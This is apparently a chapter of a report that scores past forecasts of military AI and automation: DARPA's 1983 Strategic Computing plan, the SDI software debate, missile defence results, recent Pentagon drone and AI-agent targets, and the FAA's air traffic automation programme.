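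Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasts be conditional on investment and that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. In an invented example, a forecaster could give the blackout project a 50 per cent chance of success by 2037 if the government maintains the full budget, and a 20 per cent chance if it halves the budget. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of the cut, the overall probability is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38 per cent. Stating the chance of the cut separately from the chances of success lets a reader see whether the forecaster is optimistic about the technology or about the money.

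## Battle management forecasts of the 1980s and their outcome

In 1983 the United States began two programmes that depended on computers to help manage battles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the armed forces, published a ten-year plan for military AI. President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Both programmes led to forecasts that we can now compare with events.

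### DARPA's ten-year plan

DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to surprises on the spot. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) gives the example of a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. In a recent conflict, the other side had the same radar and found that aircraft could beat it by approaching in groups of four, then splitting in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it lost all four. The solution was simple, but nobody in the field could apply it, so engineers had to recreate the problem at home, write new software and fly it out, which took several days.

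It chose three applications. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would scout up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h. The Pilot's Associate would help a fighter pilot monitor the aircraft, revise the mission and choose tactics. The third was a battle management system for a group of warships around an aircraft carrier.

The naval system would show the commander the whole battle area, suggest what the enemy might intend, and simulate the likely result of each response. Once the commander chose a response, it would write the plan, send it out, and check whether events matched the simulation. It would revise its rules after each phase of the fighting. It would mostly advise, and the only action it would take after approval would be to issue the plan.

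DARPA expected to build much of this from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. It estimated that the naval system would need 20,000 rules and ten billion instructions per second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average, and the most powerful conventional computers executed 30 to 40 million instructions per second. DARPA's estimates were rough, and came partly from scaling up laboratory experiments. For the land vehicle's vision, it gave 10 to 100 billion instructions per second in one section and a trillion operations per second in another.

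The plan set targets by US fiscal year, which ends in September. The language milestones were designed around battle management. By 1988 a program would understand paragraph-length intelligence reports about air threats, by 1990 a planning assistant would hold a conversation about a task, and by 1993 a system would support planning by several users at once. Speech recognition would handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words in 1988 and 10,000 in 1992.

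DARPA gave no probabilities, but it called the goals achievable and warned that the choice of applications might change. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) gave more reason for doubt. This panel of Pentagon advisers supported DARPA's approach, but its members couldn't agree on when the applications would arrive and published their conflicting views in signed appendices. They contrasted a laboratory demonstration that used 100 rules and had a day to answer with a life-or-death application that needed 10,000 rules and had to answer within a second. They also warned that collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined.

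DARPA deliberately made some of the targets ambitious. According to the Good Science Project, a research policy group, DARPA's Clinton Kelly asked vision researchers what the land vehicle could achieve and by when. He thought their answers far too conservative and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought it foolish to promise specific applications, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed such promises to win the budget.

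### Scoring the hardware and the reasoning

In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the DARPA programme of the same name, Roland and Shiman (2002) estimate that the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research from 1983 to 1993. They conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but had much more success developing fast computers.

The table scores six of the dated targets, using the hit window of 30 per cent of the lead time on either side. The first two are hardware targets.

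| Target set in 1983 | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion operations per second for signal processing | 1986 | A parallel computer released in April 1987 sustained 2 to 10 billion on large problems by 1988 | Hit or narrow miss |
| A trillion operations per second for signal processing | "End of a decade" | A supercomputer passed a trillion in December 1996 | Miss if due in 1990, borderline if due in 1993 |
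| 1,000-word speech recognition in quiet conditions | 1988 | 94 per cent accuracy at close to normal speed in autumn 1989 | Hit |
| 200-word recognition of any speaker under severe noise and stress | 1989 | Still not possible in early 1990 | Probable miss |
| Recognising landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | 1990 | Progress by 1990, but no comprehensive vision system | Probable miss |
| 10,000-word recognition of any speaker, with natural grammar | 1992 | In 1990 the aim was 5,000 words by 1993 | Probable miss |

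The comparison for the first two rows is loose, because DARPA had specialised signal processors in mind and the machines that reached those speeds were more general. "End of a decade" could mean 1990 or ten years from the plan. Most of the targets were also set less than ten years ahead, so they were not long-range forecasts.

The hardware forecast was still impressive, because DARPA could not have made it by extending the existing trend. Conventional computers were getting at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. Even at 30 per cent, going from 40 million to ten billion instructions per second would have taken 21 years, until 2004. DARPA bet that machines with many processors working at once would get there sooner. The Roland and Shiman history describes one such machine, the second model of the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 processors and reached the ten-billion range by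 1988. It was hard to program for most purposes, though, so a computer with enough nominal speed might still be no help in running an expert system.

The speech results are harder to judge. Roland and Shiman conclude that the work on speech and language met or exceeded the 1983 goals, and the Good Science Project reports that managers never had to lower the 10,000-word target. But Roland and Shiman also report that in 1990 the programme's systems could handle neither natural grammar nor speech under noise and stress, and that the manager was aiming for 5,000 words.

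The disagreement probably comes from scoring the conditions separately. By 1990 one product could recognise 30,000 words, but it had to adapt to a particular speaker first and worked at 30 words a minute. Another system could understand any speaker, but only within a 1,000-word vocabulary. Pilots had tested a third, with a 200-word vocabulary, in F-16 fighters. Developers had beaten the vocabulary target and made progress on the others, but the 1992 milestone required one system to handle a large vocabulary, natural grammar and any speaker.

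DARPA also misjudged which technologies were most mature. In 1983 it called the advances in expert systems perhaps the most stunning of all, but Roland and Shiman count expert systems and vision as the two greatest disappointments. Programmers could write useful expert systems for particular jobs, but nobody combined the various reasoning methods into a general system that others could adapt.

Budget cuts may explain part of the gap between hardware and reasoning. DARPA's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, under an office director who thought the field lacked new ideas and preferred to back whatever was advancing fastest. But the problems with expert systems and vision had appeared before the cuts, despite several years of generous funding.

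### What the three applications delivered

Battle management came closest to success. The navy received two expert systems for planning, one of which helped the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor keep track of its ships. According to the Good Science Project, developers set up a test room near the headquarters that received the same live data but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system went into the test room in June 1986, and by 1987 it could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours.

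According to Roland and Shiman, both systems were fully operational by the late 1980s, several years before the ten-year plan ended, and the navy used them extensively. They were in service in the strict sense, but they were planning tools for a headquarters that had hours to plan, while DARPA had described a system that would follow a carrier group's battle as it happened. A prototype of a separate shipboard version went to sea in 1986 but was too slow to run in real time.

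The Pilot's Associate was demonstrated convincingly but never entered service. Its five expert systems handled mission planning, aircraft status, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. The system took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The air force reasonably expected faster computers to close this sixfold gap within a few years.

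Faster computers could not solve the other problems. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. Lockheed added a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do and make the advice fit. The system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft relative to each other. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach the cockpit. Two air force officers on the project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that it had needed technology that didn't exist, including better ways to reason under uncertainty and to verify such a system.

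The Autonomous Land Vehicle at first seemed ahead of schedule. In 1983 DARPA had described a laboratory robot that needed 15 minutes of computing per metre as it moved along a corridor. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in 1,000 seconds. It was 900 times faster than the laboratory robot, but its task was easier because it only had to follow an empty road. It reached 10 km/h that November and 20 km/h over the next year or so. Extrapolating from those speeds would have given 60 km/h by about 1988.

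The vehicle's speed on a familiar road was a poor measure of progress. The Good Science Project reports that small changes in light, shadow and road surface changed the vehicle's behavior from day to day. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. The contractor, Martin Marietta, spent so much time preparing for demonstrations that it had little left for testing new methods. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle steered itself around gullies, bushes and rocks, but the army had shown little interest, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued with a slower and cheaper vehicle, which by 1993 still could not do what DARPA had promised in 1983.

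One of the programme's most useful results was DART, a planning tool that was not among the three applications. In 1990 the US military used it to organise the movement of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DART allocated cargo to ships and aircraft, which planners had done largely by hand over days or weeks. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's value in the Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme, but they don't show how anyone calculated this. Even so, a forecaster who scored only the 1983 applications would have missed an important coordinating system that was in use.

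### The dispute over missile defence software

DARPA had called defence against nuclear missiles an extreme case because it would have to react so quickly that people would rely almost completely on automation. A missile would take about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. SDI's planners wanted to begin shooting within minutes of launch, using satellites and other weapons against thousands of warheads and many more decoys. Software would have to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons, check for hits and try again.

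David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel that advised the SDI Organization on battle management software, and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a series of short essays in which he argued that nobody could justifiably trust the software.

First, the programmers would not know what they were defending against. They would have to write rules for telling warheads from decoys before seeing the enemy's latest decoys, and the enemy would design those decoys to defeat the rules. They also could not know which satellites and communication links would survive the opening minutes of an attack.

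Second, nobody could test the system realistically. Simulations would include only the surprises their designers had thought of, and tests of small attacks would reveal little about large ones. An engineer can safely assume that a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, but a program that handles 10 targets and 20 may still fail at 15, because a different number can trigger a different sequence of instructions.

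Third, there would be no second attempt. Parnas pointed out that large military programs become dependable only after people use them and correct the errors, sometimes in the field. In DARPA's own radar example, the engineers needed several days to fix a simple flaw, while a nuclear attack would be over within an hour.

Parnas accepted that the software might happen to work, but argued that nobody could know this beforehand, so a government could not safely give up its other defences and rely on it. In terms of the three senses of "feasible", he forecast that the system could never be qualified.

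The panel he had left, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported to the SDI Organization in December 1985. It agreed that battle management was the hardest part of the project, and criticised contractors for designing the weapons before the software. But it concluded that software methods available within several years would be good enough if the design was decentralised. Small groups of weapons and sensors would fight with little coordination between groups, so engineers could test each group separately and the loss of one would not disable the others.

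Decentralisation makes the software simpler but wastes interceptors. Suppose 100 warheads face 300 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of a hit. If a central program assigns three interceptors to each warhead, about 3 warheads get through (100 × 0.3³). If each interceptor picks a warhead at random, six may go to one warhead and none to another, and about 12 warheads get through (100 × (1 − 0.7/100)³⁰⁰). With random choice, keeping the number down to 3 would take more than 500 interceptors. Real groups would do better by dividing up the sky, so random choice is close to the worst case. The Eastport group thought some waste was acceptable in return for software that people could build and test.

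Parnas replied that the groups would not be independent enough for this to work. They would need each other's sensor data to tell warheads from decoys, and if one group failed, its neighbours would face more targets. Each group would also have to do almost everything the whole system did, so its software would be nearly as hard to write. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether good results from individual groups could justify confidence in the whole system.

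*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), came closer to Parnas's view. It concluded that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it fought a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of expected performance, which is clear enough to score. But it defined a significant probability only as one large enough to take seriously, which could mean 5 per cent or 50. The forecast also applied only to a nuclear attack against a completed shield. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the shield, so the forecast was never tested.

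### What later missile defences tested

Smaller missile defences have since provided evidence on some of these claims. The clearest case for Parnas came in February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office traced the failure to a timing error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for a tenth was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the accumulated error had reached a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

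The Patriot's software had passed its tests, but it failed because it was run for longer without a restart than the army had expected. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, too late for the soldiers but in time for the next attack. SDI would not have had a second attempt after such a failure.

Later wars are evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that software cannot manage a defence against many missiles at once. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, has intercepted thousands of rockets, using software to select those that threaten populated areas. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners reported stopping nearly all of them. Forces from several countries took part in the defence, which gives some support to the Eastport group's view that defences should be organised as separate groups with limited coordination.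 In October 2024 Iran launched about 200 ballistic missiles, and considerably more got through than in April.

These results don't refute Parnas's main argument, because the defenders had years of smaller attacks to learn from and the weapons were not nuclear. If 300 nuclear warheads were launched and 99 per cent stopped, three would still arrive. The US system against long-range missiles has hit its target in little more than half of its intercept tests since 1999, and testers planned those tests in advance, usually with one target. No missile defence has faced a large nuclear attack with unfamiliar decoys, and the designers of any future US shield will have the same difficulty testing against one.

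### Predicting parts and predicting a working whole

Forecasts of components in the 1980s were often a few years too early, while forecasts of complete systems sometimes failed altogether. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a complete system needs every part to be ready and to work with the others. Suppose each of the five expert systems in the Pilot's Associate had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready by 1993. The chance of all five being ready would have been 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of then getting them to work together in time, the chance of a finished system would have been 16 per cent. A forecaster who judged each part likely could easily have judged the whole system likely too.

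The parts are rarely independent, and the combined probability would be higher if they tended to succeed together. A single advance in computing might have helped all five expert systems, for example. The 50 per cent chance of making them work together is harder to estimate, because some problems appear only when the parts are connected. One such problem was the conflicting advice in the Pilot's Associate, which testing the tactics program alone would not have revealed.

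People can make up for a system's missing parts when they have the chance. The navy's planning tools were useful without being able to interpret the enemy's intentions, because officers could supply that judgement and had hours to correct a bad plan, whereas an SDI commander would have had minutes. This suggests that forecasters should allow much more time between working components and a working system when the machine has to act alone than when it advises people who can do the rest.

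The test room at Pearl Harbor also gave forecasters better evidence than a list of milestones. By 1987 a complete, if limited, system had worked there with real data and its intended users, whereas the land vehicle's demonstrations had shown only that it could follow a road its engineers already knew. Nobody has found an equivalent of the test room for missile defence, because a copy of the live data would not include the attack the system is meant to stop.

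## Military forecasts since 2000

In its 1983 plan, DARPA promised Congress results in return for funding and predicted what computers would be able to do. Most dated statements about military AI since 2000 also mix targets with forecasts. A target is an instruction to finish something by a certain date, while a forecast is a belief about what will happen. An official who privately sees a 30 per cent chance of meeting a deadline may still set it, because people tend to work faster with one. Missing the target then doesn't show that the official's forecast was wrong, but a record of missed targets helps outsiders decide how much to discount the next target.

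### Targets for unmanned and "AI-ready" forces

In 2000 Congress set goals for a third of the US armed forces' deep strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both goals. All US long-range bombers still had crews in 2010, although armed drones such as the Predator were in heavy use. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army would fall well short of the vehicle goal, which she called "pretty aggressive". She said the goal had proved too expensive and technically difficult, though ground robots were useful for jobs such as neutralising roadside bombs, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

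Accounts of the vehicle goal differ on what it covered. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* applies it only to Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new Army vehicles. Defense Daily applies it to all US ground combat vehicles, and FedScoop describes it as covering 30 per cent of all Army vehicles, which would include trucks. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, so on the narrowest reading the one-third goal had no fleet to apply to in 2015.

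The Department of Defense counts a vehicle as unmanned if a person drives it by remote control, so none of these readings required a machine to decide anything. The Army therefore missed a much easier goal than getting vehicles to coordinate.

*AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, called for an "AI-ready" military by 2025. This target was broader than the previous one and harder to check. Troops would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to define a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021. It thought people should remain at the centre of command "for the foreseeable future", which gives no date to check.

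The Pentagon met part of this target just in time by launching GenAI.mil, a service that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, in December 2025, but its data was less ready. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, ordered its components to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days. A memorandum had already required such catalogues in May 2021. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a roadmap for building a "data-ready, AI-enabled force" in July, more than six months after the commission's deadline.

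Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched the Replicator programme in August 2023 to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with large numbers of cheap drones. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025 (Department of Defense, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by then. DefenseScoop (2025) reported the same from several current and former officials.

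Others described the same result as a success. MeriTalk reported "major progress", citing hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) quotes the programme's former director in its headline and describes the goal as procuring thousands of drones. The original goal was to field "multiple thousands", and a drone on contract may not exist yet. Even 999 delivered drones would be about half of 2,000, the smallest number that "multiple thousands" could reasonably mean.

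In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt forecast the delay, telling Congress that the Pentagon's acquisition system could not act on Replicator's timelines except in very limited circumstances, outside the normal budget rules. He was broadly right, and his reason had nothing to do with AI. In a Belfer Center history of Replicator, former officials describe a long pattern of changing requirements, schedule slips and cultural resistance to new equipment.

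Replicator could also have met its target with thousands of drones that never divided a task among themselves. The Pentagon did hire seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. The Congressional Research Service thought that swarming would probably require further advances in AI, communications or both.

China's official targets are later and vaguer. In 2017 its government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper aimed to "basically" complete military modernisation by 2035 and to have world-class forces by the middle of the century. Chinese strategists expect this modernisation to include "intelligentised" warfare, built on AI and unmanned systems. None of the targets specifies what machines would be allowed to do, so China could claim to have met the 2035 target with almost any division of work between people and software.

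| Who set the target, and when | Target | Due | Machine authority required | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2000 | A third of deep strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | None | Missed |
| US Congress, 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | None | Missed by a wide margin |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | An "AI-ready" military | 2025 | Mostly advice, with people in command | Partly met, with no agreed test |
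| Kathleen Hicks, 2023 | Several thousand autonomous systems fielded | August 2025 | "Autonomous", otherwise unspecified | Hundreds delivered by the deadline |
| Chinese government, 2017 | World leadership in AI | 2030 | Unspecified | Not yet due |
| Chinese government, 2019 | Military modernisation basically complete | 2035 | Unspecified | Not yet due |

### Forecasts for 2020 to 2040

A 2005 Pentagon roadmap included a graph of when unmanned aircraft would take over work from fighter pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* called it surprising that this could begin as early as 2020. The forecast had drones starting to do the work of older fighters such as the F-16 between 2020 and 2025, and complementing newer ones between 2025 and 2030. The US Air Force flew the first prototypes of its drone fighters in 2025, so the first part of the forecast was too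 early. However, "as early as 2020" is hard to score because it only rules out earlier dates.

In 2017, RAND held three workshops of 15 to 19 people, including nuclear specialists and AI researchers, to discuss how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) judged it reasonable to expect that by then an AI could advise leaders on at least some decisions about escalation, without being directly connected to the launchers. RAND's summary of the study, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), called AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely.

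Workshop participants disagreed about harder tasks. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought AI could let a country track and target an enemy's nuclear launchers. Another group, including a prominent expert on neural networks that generate fake examples, thought the enemy could always fool the system. Geist and Lohn pointed out that this capability could be dangerous even if it didn't work, because a country that believed its launchers were exposed might build new weapons or act sooner in a crisis.

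A language model can already write advice on escalation, so the weakest kind of demonstration is easy. Qualifying such a system would be much harder. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so testers could compare the advice only with simulations and expert opinion. Policy is less of an obstacle, because an AI that only advises would be compatible with the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

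NATO's Science and Technology Organization publishes a report on technology trends every few years. In the 2020 edition, which covered the period to 2040, it predicted that AI and autonomy would significantly disrupt military capabilities within five to ten years, if they weren't doing so already. This prediction is almost impossible to get wrong because it also allows for disruption that had already begun. The next two editions also covered 20 years each, to 2043 and 2045.

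Two groups of students at the US Army War College gave numerical probabilities in 2023, which makes their forecasts easier to check. In *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023) gave a 71 to 85 per cent chance that by 2040 command and control would move substantially towards human-on-the-loop systems, in which machines act and people can intervene. They expected AI agents to replace or assist many of the staff officers around a commander. They also gave a 31 to 45 per cent chance that an enforceable international standard for AI would exist by 2035. They labelled this "unlikely", but it is still probable enough to plan for.

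*Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023) made bolder forecasts. It gave an 86 to 99 per cent chance that autonomous drone swarms would cause a revolution in military affairs by 2035. It also gave a 71 to 85 per cent chance of "techno-sentient warfare", a partly automated form of war, and roughly even odds on whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

Some of these numbers look too high. Techno-sentient warfare includes quantum computing by definition, so it can't be more likely by 2035 than useful military quantum computers. Carlson and colleagues also gave a 71 to 85 per cent chance that gene-edited, technologically enhanced soldiers would transform small special operations units by then. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that they were not subject experts, and some of their evidence came from companies such as Intel and IBM describing their own future products.

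| Forecast | Date | Machine authority | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon roadmap, 2005: drones begin air combat missions | 2020 at the earliest | Unspecified | US prototypes have flown |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018: AI can advise on some nuclear escalation decisions | 2040 | Advises | Open; no public evidence of a qualified system |
| NATO, 2020: AI and autonomy disrupt military capabilities | 2025–30 | Unspecified | Too vague to score |
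| Carlson and colleagues, 2023: autonomous swarms revolutionise war, 86–99% | 2035 | Acts alone | Open; small groups of drones in combat |
| Adams and colleagues, 2023: command and control mostly on the loop, 71–85% | 2040 | Acts alone, supervised | Open |

### Command and control in late 2026

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a first, "minimum viable" version in February 2024. A year later, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no comprehensive framework for guiding the work and measuring progress. One of the best-known tools is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real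 time. Object detection helps people make decisions, but assigning weapons to targets is a separate task.

In May 2026 the office's head, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, was proving the power of AI in war. Stanley (2026) treated its effectiveness as settled and said the question was now how to extend it to more than three million users. That is roughly the Department's entire workforce, most of whom will never assign a weapon to a target, so the number of users is a poor measure of progress in battle management. Stanley's office is also responsible for these programmes, so independent figures on errors would be better evidence. The campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March 2026 that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

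The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 is the Pentagon's third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Another, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. The strategy does not specify how much authority machines would have in either project, so an agent that drafts plans and one that fires weapons could both fit the description.

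Hegseth set a deadline of 9 July 2026, six months after his order, for the first demonstrations by prospective users. In September the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office still described Agent Network in almost the same words as the January strategy, and its public list of projects included no results. The demonstrations may have taken place in private, since project leaders report monthly to senior officials, so it is already difficult for anyone outside the Pentagon to tell whether the target was met.

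Golden Dome, a planned missile defence for the whole United States, has the most ambitious date. President Trump announced it in May 2025 and said it would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. That allows less than four years for a system that resembles the missile shield of the 1980s. Kott and Perconti estimate that a typical major programme takes about two decades. In late 2026 Golden Dome was still in development, and nobody had tested the complete system. Its planned orbital interceptors would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while the missile's engines were burning, so a crew would have little time to approve each shot. Anyone who forecasts that Golden Dome will be operational by 2029 should therefore specify whether they expect it to fire without approval.

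Ukraine provides the best combat evidence of machines dividing up work. Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, said in 2025 that soldiers had used its program to coordinate small groups of drones in more than 100 combat missions. The groups typically had three drones, and sometimes as many as eight. People still chose the target and authorised the attack, while the software handled part of the coordination within the group. These missions are weak evidence about how a swarm of hundreds would perform, because the mission count comes from the company and coordination can fail in far fewer ways in a group of eight.

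Adams and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Ukrainian developers had built individual drones able to find and attack targets without supervision. A drone that does this alone doesn't coordinate with others, so forecasters who count it as a swarm will overestimate how far coordination has advanced.

### Speed, numbers and rivalry

People who expect early dates often cite speed first. General John Murray, who led US Army Futures Command, said the Pentagon might have to relax its rules for defeating drone swarms because humans decide much more slowly than machines. Adams and colleagues cite a similar argument from RAND, that a defence could be too slow to work if people had to approve every shot. The argument is convincing for defence against incoming weapons, where the Patriot and some ships' guns can already fire automatically under human supervision, but much less so for planning a campaign,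 where commanders usually have hours or days.

Human control of large numbers of drones also takes many people. Suppose a hypothetical army has 3,000 drones in the air. It needs 3,000 operators on duty if each controls one drone, but only 60 if each can supervise 50. If each drone then needs one approval an hour and each approval takes a minute, a supervisor is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. With more drones or more frequent requests, the army would have to hire more people, approve requests with less thought or let the machines act alone. An army that adopted this system to reduce the number of pilots might therefore later want to reduce the number of approvals.

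Rivalry adds pressure to move quickly. Carlson and colleagues argue that if one country's military removes people from the loop, its competitors may have to follow. Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a race and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Rivalry can bring funding and permission sooner, but it doesn't make an unreliable system work. Replicator fell short even though Hicks had justified it by competition with China.

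### Jamming, data, testing and responsibility

Jamming can both delay coordination and encourage autonomy. A drone that loses contact with its operator has to stop or decide for itself, which gives armies a reason to grant it more authority. But if jamming also cuts the links between drones, they can no longer share new information or reassign tasks. Forecasters who treat jamming only as a reason for autonomy will therefore expect coordinated swarms too early. Adams and colleagues' vision of dispersed command depends heavily on fast 6G networks, which an enemy would presumably attack first.

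Good data on war is scarce. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Lowrance of the Army's AI Task Force said in about 2020, according to FedScoop, that collecting and labelling data was very expensive and that the problem of unfamiliar urban battlefields was "not solved". His group hoped to use synthetic data, but its realism depends on the skill of the people who generate it. The 2026 strategy describes two decades of US operational data as a major advantage, but much of that data comes from fighting insurgents and may be a poor guide to a war against China's navy. An enemy can also corrupt the data or deceive the sensors. Many participants in RAND's workshop raised this danger even for a very capable AI nuclear adviser.

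Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and a new board can waive requirements that aren't set by law. He also wants the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day for 30 days. That may be possible in a simulator, but hardly with real aircraft and missiles, and a new model could replace the old one before the tests finish. Skipping tests would put systems into service sooner, but it wouldn't give anyone good reason to trust them any earlier.

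US policy slows autonomous weapons without banning them. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The laws of war add requirements that are hard to automate, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters and weighing expected harm to civilians against the military gain. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none was in force by autumn 2026.

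Commanders also have a personal reason for caution. They can be criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were going to commit war crimes and failed to stop them. It is much harder to say what a commander should have known about software that changes every month. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told FedScoop that unmanned vehicles shift some of the mental burden on commanders to people lower in the chain of command, rather than simply reducing it. A colonel who no longer supervises each truck still needs someone who does, and that person may be reluctant to give up the power to say no while remaining responsible for the result.

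## Forecasts of automated air traffic and power grid control

Air traffic control and power grids give forecasters better evidence than weapons do, because they operate every day and public auditors report on many of the delays in automating them. The best-documented forecast is a US plan from the early 1980s to automate air traffic control. Most of the plan failed, even though Congress provided most of the requested funding.

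### The promises of the 1980s

In January 1982 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, published a plan to modernise the system by 2000. Controllers then kept aircraft apart using radar screens and a paper strip for each flight. The main project, the Advanced Automation System (AAS), would replace computers and workstations in airport towers, in the facilities that handle traffic near airports, and in the "en route" centres that handle traffic between those areas.

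AAS would also run new software, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), which would take over decisions in stages. AERA 1 would check planned routes for conflicts, where aircraft would come too close together. AERA 2 would suggest solutions, and AERA 3 would control the traffic itself while people supervised. The FAA's 1985 plan was to have AERA 1 in operation in 1993 and AERA 2 and 3 by 2000, according to *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer who worked on AERA at the non-profit MITRE Corporation.

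In August 1982, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment criticised the FAA in its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* for making no allowance for delays in the schedule, which one expert called a "no-problems scenario". Some experts also doubted that people could step in effectively when such a highly automated system failed.

The FAA was in a hurry partly because it forecast that traffic would overwhelm its computers. But its ten-year traffic forecasts had been too high for 15 years, often by half or more. The workloads it forecast in 1970 for 1981, for example, were 50 to 180 per cent too high. An agency that overestimates traffic will probably also set its deadlines too early.

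### How the Advanced Automation System slipped

The cost estimates rose steadily. The table draws on three documents from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor: *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986), *Air Traffic Control* (1992), and *Advanced Automation System*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Li, 1994).

| Date of estimate | Cost of AAS | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
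| 1983 | $2.5 billion | Complete in 1996 |
| 1986 | $3.2 billion | In steps from 1991 |
| 1988 | $4.3 billion | Complete in 1998 |
| 1992 | About $5 billion | Six years later than the 1983 date |
| Late 1993 | $5.9 billion | First workstations in October 1996 |
| March 1994 | $6.5–7.3 billion | First workstations probably 20 months later still |

At least one team had foreseen the increase. Nelson says MITRE's 1987 estimate, which allowed for risk, was well above the FAA's and very close to the figure the FAA reached seven years later. He is relying on memory and no longer has the exact results.

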